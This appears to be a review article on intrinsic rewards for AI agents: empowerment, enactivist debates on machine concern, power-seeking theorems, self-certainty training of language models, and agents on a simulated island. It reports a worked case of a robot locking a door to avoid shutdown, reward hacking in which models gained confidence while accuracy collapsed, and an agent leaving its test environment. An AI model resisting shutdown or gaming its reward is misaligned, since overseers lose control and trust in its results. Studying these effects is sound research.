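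Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. Unlike the original measure, it involves no maximisation and depends on how the agent actually behaves. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero there, however large that action's effect. The researchers gave their agents varied goals, which produced varied behaviour.

In two simple text games, the estimates were close to directly calculated values. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In a test of four models on copies of real websites, agents with higher estimated empowerment generally did better at their tasks on three of the four types of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part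 there was reasoning about prices.

Some agents got high empowerment estimates for the wrong reasons. On the copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 left the test environment for outside websites in 40 per cent of its attempts. Its estimate was high because it could go to so many places, but it did badly at its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the method counted as influence.

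Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains more access. Agents had to find a hidden username and password before they could use a shop's administration page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, while typing an invalid one scored −0.11. The difference suggests a way to detect an agent gaining control without listing every dangerous action in advance. But the true quantity cannot be negative, so the estimate for invalid passwords was off by at least 0.11 bits, which is not much less than the score for a valid one.

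## The argument that an empowerment-seeking agent has concerns of its own

The agents in Salge and colleagues' block world avoided lava, so an observer might say that they cared about staying alive, just as one might say that a thermostat cares about the temperature. Enactivists have set out conditions under which such a statement would be literally true, and two researchers have argued that an agent that maximises empowerment could meet them.

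### Existing by keeping going

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, asked how an engineer could build a machine for which things matter from its own point of view, not only from the designer's. They rejected the usual method of adding a value signal. One robot they discuss had two extra inputs that represented hunger and thirst. The inputs affected its behavior, but in their view, saying that the robot wanted to drink is only a metaphor. Their argument would also apply to the thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues' search found.

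Their alternative comes from enactivism, which treats cognition as the activity of a self-maintaining being. Enactivism claims that things matter only to a being that could cease to exist, an idea that comes mainly from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas observed that a target-seeking torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, while an animal has to keep its metabolism going to exist at all. He called the organism's condition "needful freedom" because an organism doesn't depend on any particular matter but needs to keep replacing the matter it is made of. Jonas thought that an organism is concerned with its own existence because it can fail to do this.

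Froese and Ziemke turned the idea into two requirements. The first is constitutive autonomy, which a system has if its own processes generate and sustain it as a distinct thing under precarious conditions, meaning that it would fall apart if they stopped. The standard example is a living cell. Its metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals together, so neither could last without the other. The definition does not mention chemistry, and enactivists have also applied it to nervous and immune systems.

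Constitutive autonomy alone gives a system a crude standard, by which anything that does not destroy it is good. Froese and Ziemke therefore also require adaptivity, which they take from Ezequiel Di Paolo. An adaptive system detects whether it is drifting towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before reaching that limit. A bacterium does this when it swims towards food and away from poison.

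The limit has to be the system's own. Other researchers had imagined a robot that must keep moving on a table top without falling off. Froese and Ziemke point out that an experimenter could also require the robot to stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure only for the experimenter.

These requirements are hard for engineers to meet. If a system must generate its own identity, they can't design it directly or evolve it by choosing among candidates, because both methods specify beforehand what the agent is. Froese and Ziemke want designers to build an environment in which an agent could form by itself. They say their requirements are necessary for a point of view but may not be sufficient. In a footnote, they concede that the link between precarious existence and having a point of view is not logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by how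 coherent the resulting theory is. This will probably not persuade a reader who already doubts the link.

### The case for empowerment

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) took these requirements as given and tried to show in four steps that empowerment satisfies them.

1. An agent with material and energy needs can meet them only if it can change its surroundings and perceive the change. Empowerment measures this ability. An agent with zero empowerment will therefore decay, and it cannot recover without outside help, so zero marks the limit of its viability.
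2. By keeping its empowerment above zero, an agent preserves its ability to keep its empowerment above zero. The process maintains itself, much as living systems do in the theory of the biologists Maturana and Varela, on which enactivism builds. This gives the agent constitutive autonomy.
3. Empowerment comes in degrees and depends on what the agent could do next. The agent can therefore tell safer situations from more dangerous ones and move towards the safer ones, which is adaptivity.
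4. If the agent's existence is precarious, the importance it assigns to things reflects what they mean for its continued existence. On the enactivists' own terms, that is "genuine concern".

They illustrate the third step with an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. Nothing can damage this agent gradually, because it is either on the bridge or has fallen off. Suppose it has 2 bits of empowerment on the bridge and 0 after a fall, and that a gust has a 5 per cent chance of blowing it off from the middle and a 40 per cent chance from the edge. After a gust, it has 1.9 bits on average if it was in the middle and 1.2 if it was at the edge. It therefore has a reason to keep to the middle, even though it is unharmed in both places.

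Guckelsberger and Salge prefer empowerment to narrower variables that a homeostatic agent might regulate, such as battery charge, because a robot that is switched off can have a full battery but has no empowerment. They also cite an earlier simulation in which agents that maximised empowerment kept themselves alive when energy was very scarce, although nobody had defined death as bad.

They acknowledge that maximising empowerment does not make an agent precarious, so the designer or the environment has to do that. They also assume that something has already established a boundary between the agent and the world, because empowerment can be calculated for any boundary. They do not ask whether meeting the enactivists' requirements is enough to give an agent a point of view.

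So if enactivists are right about what an agent needs in order to have concerns, and if somebody builds a precarious agent with its own boundary, that agent's pursuit of empowerment would express a concern of its own. The agents in the block world would not qualify, because as long as they were away from lava, they could have stood still forever without dying.

### Zero empowerment and death

The first step is open to a simple counterexample, which Guckelsberger and Salge do not discuss. An anaesthetist has paralysed a patient and put them to sleep for an operation. For the next few minutes, nothing the patient could do would affect anything they perceive, so their empowerment is zero. But they are still alive, and their cells are repairing themselves.

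Guckelsberger and Salge have an answer to this, because they define death as the inability to recover unaided, and the patient needs a ventilator. But suppose a blow to the head leaves an animal unconscious for an hour, still breathing. It also has zero empowerment over the next few minutes, yet it recovers without help. Lengthening the horizon to two hours would make its empowerment positive, since what it does after waking would count, but whether the animal is past the limit of its viability would then depend on a number that a researcher picks. Metabolism keeps the animal alive, and empowerment measures only its interactions with the outside world, so an animal can have zero empowerment without being dead.

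A switched-off robot raises the opposite difficulty. Before the argument was published, Froese and Ziemke had already observed that a robot remains the same system whether it is on, off or out of power, whereas a living being that stops operating is no longer a living being. Guckelsberger and Salge admit that switching off most current robots is not much of a problem, because these robots do not need to repair themselves continually. They reply that a robot which nobody switches on again will eventually decay. But a bicycle left in a shed will also decay, and not because of anything it has stopped doing.

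*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, whose authors include Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, contains a better reply. It defines a terminal state as one in which the agent itself cannot act, recover or influence what comes next, even if somebody else, such as an engineer at the switch, could restore it. But by this definition the patient on the ventilator dies during the operation and comes back to life afterwards, and a robot that staff switch off every evening dies each time. The robot might also learn from experience that it will be switched back on in the morning, and then being off would not be terminal even in its own model of the world.

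### What the loop keeps in existence

Keeping empowerment above zero now helps an agent keep it above zero later, but many other things sustain themselves in the same way. The robot that collects soda cans keeps its battery charged, so it can still reach the charger. A shop that holds back enough cash to buy stock can keep earning cash. Guckelsberger and Salge would answer that charge and cash cover only part of what the robot or the shop depends on, while empowerment covers all of it.

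This loop still differs from the cell's. The cell's metabolism produces the membrane that makes the metabolism possible, and the enactivists' definition requires each process to help produce or sustain the others. An empowerment-seeking robot may protect its motors, but it does not make them, and its motors do not make the program that protects them.

Suppose an engineer replaces a robot's empowerment formula with one that rewards lying still. The robot keeps the same motors, sensors and memories, but it now lies still. It remains intact, so the empowerment formula was not part of what kept it that way. If the robot has to find its own energy, it will now let its battery run down, but if somebody else charges it, the new formula does it no harm.

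Guckelsberger and Salge also allow for an agent with no explicit formula for empowerment. Many specialised processes would each keep some part of the agent in order, and their combined effect would be to maintain its empowerment. An engineer could not replace these processes overnight. Such an agent would resemble an organism far more than any of the agents described so far, but mostly because of the processes that maintain it.

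Another reason to doubt that empowerment-seeking is a form of self-maintenance is that the agent would presumably exchange its body for one with more options if it could. Empowerment can be used to compare different bodies, which allowed Klyubin and colleagues to evolve an agent's sensors and motors with it. The agent might keep exchanging bodies until nothing of the original was left. An organism keeps its organisation while replacing its matter, but this agent would give up its organisation too if that increased its empowerment enough.

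A related theory, occupancy maximisation, has drawn criticism for assuming the same boundary between agent and environment. It describes agents that seek as much variety as possible in their future actions and states. In simulations, these agents head straight for food when their energy is low and otherwise roam about. They avoid death because the experimenters modelled it as a state in which nothing varies. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that, in a more realistic model, death breaks down the boundary between the agent and its environment, which increases disorder. Death should therefore attract such an agent unless its model already separates agent from environment.

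Empowerment avoids the worst of this problem because it counts only variety that the agent can control, and a dead agent has no control over its scattered remains. But to write the formula, one must first specify which variables are the agent's actions and which are its sensor readings. A programmer chose that boundary in the grid worlds, whereas a cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

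Guckelsberger and Salge have given good reasons to think that empowerment could guide an agent that already had something to lose. But something other than empowerment would have to put the agent in that precarious position, which seems to be the main reason its empowerment score would matter to it.

### Habits as something to lose

Froese later helped develop a less demanding proposal. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) accept that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves. They take up Di Paolo's earlier suggestion that engineers could build robots that form habits.

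Smoking a cigarette every morning does not help a person survive. But the neural and muscular processes behind the habit depend on the smoker repeating it, so the habit is precarious in its own right and dies out if they stop. Kiverstein and colleagues call a self-sustaining organisation of such habits sensorimotor autonomy. A robot with this autonomy would evaluate situations by whether they helped or hindered its habits, and on this view it would have a perspective of its own without a metabolism.

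This gives a robot something to lose, although the robot would still exist after losing it. The standard may also be too easy to meet. A neural network that keeps training on its own recent behaviour can lose a skill it stops practising, but few people would conclude that the skill matters to the network. Kiverstein and colleagues set a stricter standard, which also requires the processes behind the habits to depend on one another.

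They hope to describe such systems with the free-energy principle, a mathematical theory in which organisms act to stay in the states they expect to be in. They acknowledge that the same mathematics describes a pair of swinging pendulums. To exclude cases like the pendulums, they count only systems that choose actions for their expected future effects. They also say that some of the formal models their proposal needs do not exist yet.

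An agent that maximises empowerment would be an odd candidate for this kind of autonomy. It does whatever leaves it the most options, so it would drop any habit that reduced them.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, May 2026) considers intrinsic rewards in general and distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it applies are its own. A program that learns from labelled examples does not evaluate itself, because people supply the right answers. A thermostat-like controller registers how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by its results, but the designer supplies the reward function.

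Rafiee and Sutton think intrinsic rewards bring agents closer to autonomy because designers fix less of what counts as success in advance. The robot dog's designers, for example, chose learning progress as the standard but did not choose the activities that would meet it. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense, with standards that arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized".

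They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned skills as possibilities. If keeping a battery charged is enough, some robots already maintain themselves. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can specify and inspect, and counts existing homeostatic agents as precarious. Froese and Ziemke would consider a limit specified by the designer to be the wrong kind.

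### A robot that would hinder its own shutdown

Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to prevent people from switching it off, because deactivation reduces its empowerment to zero. This conclusion holds despite all of the objections above. They mention it in passing while explaining why zero empowerment resembles death. They deduced it from the definition of empowerment and did not test it on a robot.

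Suppose a robot can go to any of four rooms in one step and can tell the rooms apart. It has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment when it is on and 0 when it is off. An operator is coming to switch it off, and the robot can either carry on as usual or lock the door. Carrying on leads to 0 bits and locking the door leads to 2, so it locks the door. If the only way to keep the operator out were to barricade itself where it could reach only two rooms, it would still have 1 bit, so it would choose the barricade.

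If the robot is unsure whether the operator will come, it has to weigh the options it might lose in a shutdown against those it would certainly give up by using the barricade. If the probability of shutdown is p, carrying on leaves it with 2(1 − p) bits on average, so the barricade is better only when p is above 0.5.

The robot has more to lose from shutdown if it adds up its empowerment over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, 2 bits at every step forever add up to 200 bits, and the robot would lose all of them if it were shut down permanently. If it expects somebody to switch it back on after ten steps, it would lose only about 19 bits. Reliably restarting robots would therefore weaken their resistance to shutdown, but a robot would still resist whenever doing so reduced its total by less than about 19 bits.

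This requires the robot to have a model that connects the operator with the loss of control, and to plan far enough ahead. A robot that plans five steps ahead will do nothing about an operator who is twenty steps away.

The robot would lock the door even without a metabolism, a boundary of its own making or a precarious existence, and even if enactivists are right that nothing matters to it. Doubting that machines can have concerns is therefore no reason for a designer to worry less about what the robot will do.

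*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* recommends building vulnerable, mortal agents that maximise empowerment. It acknowledges that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. It also argues that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people, and predicts that they will be cautious about irreversible actions, which close off options.

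The point about caution is reasonable, but the paper describes entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible, so an agent with this kind of caution should be especially reluctant to accept a shutdown it expects to be permanent. The experiments the paper cites involve tasks such as finding food and helping a partner, and do not show that vulnerability makes an agent easier to switch off.

### Other rewards, same locked door

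Robots with ordinary task rewards may resist shutdown too. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to stay on and keep its options open.

The same robot shows why. This time, designers attach a fixed reward to each of the five states it could end up in: the four rooms and being off. The robot maximises its long-run average reward, so it will settle in the state with the highest reward. There are 120 ways to distribute five different rewards over the five states. The robot lets the operator in under the 24 that give being off the highest reward, and locks the door under the other 96.

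Turner and colleagues' theorems rest on shuffling rewards in this way, and apply to much larger environments. In one *Pac-Man* position, going left gets the player caught by a ghost, which ends the game, while going any other way leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's score.

They also define an agent's power as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain if its reward function were chosen at random and it then acted optimally. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.8 when it can choose among the four rooms and 0.5 when it is off. Its empowerment is also higher when it can choose, at 2 bits compared with 0.

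The measures can give different results. Turner and colleagues describe two situations with equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent pursue an early reward and a later one independently. The original empowerment measure does not reflect this difference because it depends only on what the agent can bring about at the end of the horizon, not on the routes it can take to get there.

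For the robot with a task, staying on is a means to something else, so its designers can look for one of the 24 distributions in which being off is best, perhaps by making it the most rewarding state once the work is done. They can't do this with an empowerment reward, because mutual information cannot be negative and a robot that is off always has the lowest possible score. Staying on is therefore part of the aim. Designers could still add a separate reward for accepting shutdown, but it would have to be large enough to outweigh the lost empowerment, and the robot might then start trying to get people to switch it off.

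Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems have limits. The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Designers also choose rewards for a purpose rather than at random. In some environments, gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

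The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To conclude that an agent will seize power, one has to show that no comparable concerns would hold it back.

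This objection is much weaker if empowerment is an agent's only reward. Such an agent is like a person who values nothing except money. The objection is stronger again when empowerment is one of several reward terms, because the outcome then depends on the other terms and their weights.

Thorstad also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity. How much power an empowerment-seeking agent would seek depends partly on how far ahead it looks. A robot with four possible actions can have at most 2 bits of empowerment over one step, so if it looks only one step ahead and already has 2 bits, it has no reason to take over the rest of the building. Over ten steps, the same robot could have up to 20 bits if its sensors could distinguish enough different results, so if it could so far reach only four rooms, it would still have much to gain.

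## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models by rewarding self-certainty, a measure of a model's confidence in the words it produces. They hoped models could learn to reason better without anyone checking their answers. Accuracy often improved at first, but in many longer runs it fell, sometimes to zero, while confidence kept rising.

### Learning from checked answers

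A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the usual framework of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only adds that token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete.

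In mathematics, a program can then compare the final answer with a known one, and in coding it can run tests. DeepSeek-R1 and other well-known reasoning models learned from rewards like these. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

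Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model writes one right response that earns 1 and three wrong ones that earn 0, the right one has an advantage of +1.5 and the others −0.5. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Writing answer keys and test suites takes expert work. He, Zuo and colleagues expect reliable ones to become even harder to obtain as models reach or surpass human experts (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026).

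### Replacing the check with self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, kept GRPO but replaced the check with self-certainty. They call the method Intuitor. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the T tokens of a response:

Self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V pⱼ)

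Here pₜ is the model's probability distribution at token t, U is the uniform distribution and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

Take a vocabulary of four words. If all four are equally likely, the score is zero. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is

−¼ (ln 2.8 + 3 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.43 nats

If one word has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the score is about 2.08 nats. The score has no upper limit. With probabilities of 0.9997 and three of 0.0001, it rises to 5.52 nats, although the model would nearly always choose the same word in both cases. The score also doesn't depend on which word the model picks, so it would be just as high if the model picked one of the unlikely ones.

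Zhao and colleagues chose this reward because language models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar problems, and confident answers are more often right. Suppose one of four responses has a self-certainty of 23 and the others have 21. The advantages are again +1.5 for the most confident response and −0.5 for each of the others, whether or not the most confident response is right. Even if all four are wrong, training still reinforces the most confident one.

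### What Intuitor gained

Zhao and colleagues trained models on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems, without using the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Trained on checked answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
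| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code will output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

A model rewarded for self-certainty did almost as well in mathematics as one rewarded for correct answers, and it did better on code, which neither had trained on. The researchers suggest that rewarding the whole response, and not just its final answer, helps a model generalise. The self-certainty model often reasoned in words before it wrote code. But part of its advantage on code may come from following instructions better, since in one example the model rewarded for correct answers returned only the template's placeholder line.

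The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K. Much of the training seems to have brought out abilities that the model already had, probably including school mathematics. Before training, it often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. On MMLU-Pro, the one test with a different prompt format, it improved only from 29.7 to 31.0 per cent.

The method also worked on larger models. Qwen2.5-14B's score on MATH500 rose from 67.4 to 77.0 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for training on checked answers. But the original settings failed on these models. After solving its problem, the 7-billion-parameter version would start on an unrelated one, and it did so more often as training went on. The researchers had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses per problem.

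### Rising confidence, falling accuracy

Zhao and colleagues found two ways to make training collapse. One was to score the responses with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this in their runs.

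In the other experiment, the researchers adjusted the network directly to increase self-certainty. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Under GRPO, self-certainty only determines which of the model's responses to make more likely, whereas direct optimisation can sharpen the probabilities at every token, regardless of the text's content.

Two of Intuitor's developers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, later worked on a study of programming that had less encouraging results. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using four confidence rewards. With self-certainty, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 15.2 per cent around step 50 and fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200, while the average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650. A model trained on checked answers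 scored 15.4 per cent at step 100, with responses of about 5,300 tokens. Training on self-certainty made the model more confident in both right and wrong programs, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which were right.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.0 per cent and was still 13.0 per cent at step 80, but responses had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. Accuracy without the penalty was 9.3 per cent, but that run lasted 200 steps, so comparing the two figures overstates the penalty's benefit. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty slows the decline without preventing it.

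It was hard to predict how a run would collapse. With the other three confidence rewards, runs that sampled 16 responses per problem ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the length limit, while runs that sampled 8 or 12 ended with very short ones.

One model, Qwen3-4B, did much better, scoring 41.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench after training on self-certainty and 34.6 per cent after training on checked answers. Jin and colleagues attribute this to its greater capacity, but a 7-billion-parameter coding model declined much like the smallest one, so size alone cannot explain the result. In another experiment, the smallest model scored 15.2 per cent after training on random rewards and 14.5 per cent after training on the best of the confidence rewards.

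Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, reported an even steeper fall when they used Intuitor to train Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43 per cent to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had improved steadily in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

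In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the model had to add up the proper divisors of 284, then add up the proper divisors of the result. An early version answered correctly. The final version worked out that 2 × 142 = 284 but left 142 off its list of divisors, checked the incomplete list repeatedly, and got the wrong answer. The wrong response had a self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the correct one. It was 3,641 tokens long, and training allowed only 3,072, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from responses that exceeded that limit.

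### Why confidence stops tracking correctness

He and colleagues argue that all rewards of this kind sharpen a model's initial preferences. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60 per cent of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 50 per cent. If training always favours the most common answer, the model ends up always right on the first problem and always wrong on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 45 to 50 per cent and then stops rising. A model that starts out preferring the right answer on most problems can gain a lot this way, but one that prefers wrong answers gets worse.

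This explains an early gain, but a model can also raise its self-certainty by changing how it writes. For example, a response with ten difficult tokens that score 5 each and ten routine tokens that score 25 each has an average of 15. If the model adds 80 more routine tokens, the average rises to 23. If it leaves out the difficult tokens instead, the average rises to 25. Neither change improves the reasoning, but the same reward could encourage either one, producing overlong or very short responses.

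Lu and colleagues constructed a simplified model in which accuracy first rises and then collapses. It chooses among a hesitant wrong answer, a fairly confident right answer and a very confident wrong answer, with initial probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. As training rewards confidence, the probabilities of the three answers change in proportion to

0.80 : 0.19k : 0.01k²

where k starts at 1 and keeps growing.

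| k | Hesitant and wrong | Fairly confident and right | Very confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 21.6% | 51.4% | 27.0% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 15.9% | 83.5% |

Early in training, the right answer mainly replaces the low-confidence wrong answer. Later, the very high-confidence wrong answer replaces both, even though it was so rare at the start that a test of the original model might have missed it. Lu and colleagues proved that this can happen under GRPO's ranking of responses, so ranking alone does not guarantee stability. Their proof leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model.

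Researchers disagree about what determines when the collapse happens. According to He and colleagues, the timing depends on the model's initial preferences, not on engineering choices. But Jin and colleagues found that the number of responses per problem affected how quickly the collapse happened, and Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, which stopped it from declining.

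The reward is computed entirely from the model's own probabilities, without checking its answers against a key. Maximising it can therefore destroy the reasoning ability it was meant to improve, while the training score keeps rising. This is reward hacking, because the designers wanted correct reasoning and used confidence as a substitute. A sudden change in response length is a warning sign. Although the method was meant to remove the need for known answers, designers still need some to measure the damage.

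### Attempts at repair

Lu and colleagues' repair, selective internal feedback, compares responses more strictly. The program excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens. For each remaining response, it sorts the tokens from most to least certain and averages the certainty within each of ten 100-token windows spread along this ranking. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other remaining responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. The program skips a problem if all the remaining responses earn the same reward.

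Very high certainty in one or two windows is therefore not enough to win. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. For Intuitor and checked answers, Lu and colleagues used the version of the model that scored best on a separate test during training. For selective feedback, they used the final version.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Selective feedback | Checked answers |
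|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

Simpler changes did not prevent the collapse. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident responses in each group, accuracy on MATH peaked at 75.9 per cent and then fell to 6.1 per cent by the end. Performance declined much less with selective feedback, although the accuracy of training responses still fell from 75.2 per cent in the middle of a run to 71.1 per cent at the end. Selective feedback also doesn't check whether an answer is right, so a response that is wrong but confident throughout can still be rewarded. In principle, a model could raise its certainty in most of the windows by padding its response with easy text.

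He and colleagues recommend using internal rewards on small sets of problems from a single field, where they found that training did not collapse. However, when Jin and colleagues used self-certainty training on a set of 279 programming problems, accuracy still fell, though more slowly, from 16 to 10 per cent. He and colleagues also tested rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. These rewards gave sustained improvement in early experiments, but they reintroduce a check that does not depend on the model's confidence.

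Another option is to use self-certainty only as a warm-up before training with checked answers. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 67.2 per cent on MATH500 after one pass through the training problems with self-certainty and one with checked answers, compared with 64.4 per cent after two passes with checked answers. In programming, Jin and colleagues found no such benefit. A model that switched to checked answers after 50 steps reached 15.1 per cent, about the same as one trained on them from the start, and a model that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0 per cent.

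### Rewarding surprise instead

Nothing in a language model makes confidence its natural goal. GRPO would reinforce hesitant responses just as readily if researchers reversed the sign of the score. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, did something close to this by adding a bonus for surprising text to the reward for correct answers:

B = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(tokenₜ)

The reward that Dai and colleagues call curiosity is one of Jin and colleagues' four confidence rewards with the sign reversed, so the model earns more when it is less confident. Others dispute calling such signals curiosity. The reward resembles the prediction-error bonuses given to game-playing agents, except that the model itself writes the text that earns the bonus.

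The model can therefore earn a large bonus by writing nonsense. If each token it picked had a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 0.69. If it picked at random from 50,000 equally likely tokens, the bonus is 10.8, and it would stay that high for as long as the model kept choosing at random. Dai and colleagues guard against this by capping the bonus:

total reward = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ at 4 and ω at 1. The bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a nonsensical wrong answer earns at most −0.75, while any right answer earns at least 1. Unusual right answers earn the most, and confident wrong answers earn the least because they get a smaller bonus than other wrong answers.

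On four mathematics tests, the bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus's weight constant throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2, so the gain depended on phasing the bonus out. They had also tried counting how often the model produced similar responses, as some game-playing agents did with screens. But their grouping method put most responses into the same few groups, so the counts could not be used to tell one line of reasoning from another.

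A second bonus rewarded disagreement among several networks that predicted how well a response would turn out. With 16 networks, the average was 48.6 per cent, compared with 46.5 per cent for the corresponding method without the bonus. The disagreement shrank during training, much as a novelty bonus shrinks with repeated visits to the same state.

Dai and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for correct answers can weaken the link between its confidence and its correctness. Early in training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. The difference persisted when they added the surprise bonus, because confident mistakes then earned less reward than hesitant ones.

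## Language-model agents left without a task on a simulated island

A language model can appear curious even when it receives no reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 language-model agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task or score. The agents built towers, invented sports and experimented with the island's physics, and what they learned generally helped them with later tasks. Researchers disagree about whether to call this curiosity.

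### The island

Each agent, named Eko, was the coding assistant Claude Code running on the model Claude Opus 4.7. The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest of which was called the Spire. The agent received the position, size and color of every object only as text. It could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Objects obeyed simulated physics, with an added rule that new cubes appeared if the rock landed hard enough.

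Every hour, a control program put the objects back and cleared the agent's conversation, but kept the agent's folder of files. One file recorded what had happened and another held knowledge and techniques. The program copied the second file and a summary of the first into the prompt for the next session.

Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

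### Thirty hours of towers, bowling and juggling

Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and threw the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. Agent 12 laid out a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time choosing one that wasn't on its list. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire. Some agents also rested, replying to the program's messages with a single full stop.

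Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. A thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realized that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It canceled its record, changed the timing and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play: rules the agent imposed on itself, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals it pursued for their own sake and could easily drop. A language-model judge identified 495 episodes with at least one of these signs in the 13 runs. The standard was fairly loose, since a new goal the agent set itself was enough to count. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

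### What the agents learned

Afterwards, each agent had an hour for each of four tasks on a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen identical agents with empty memory files attempted the same tasks.

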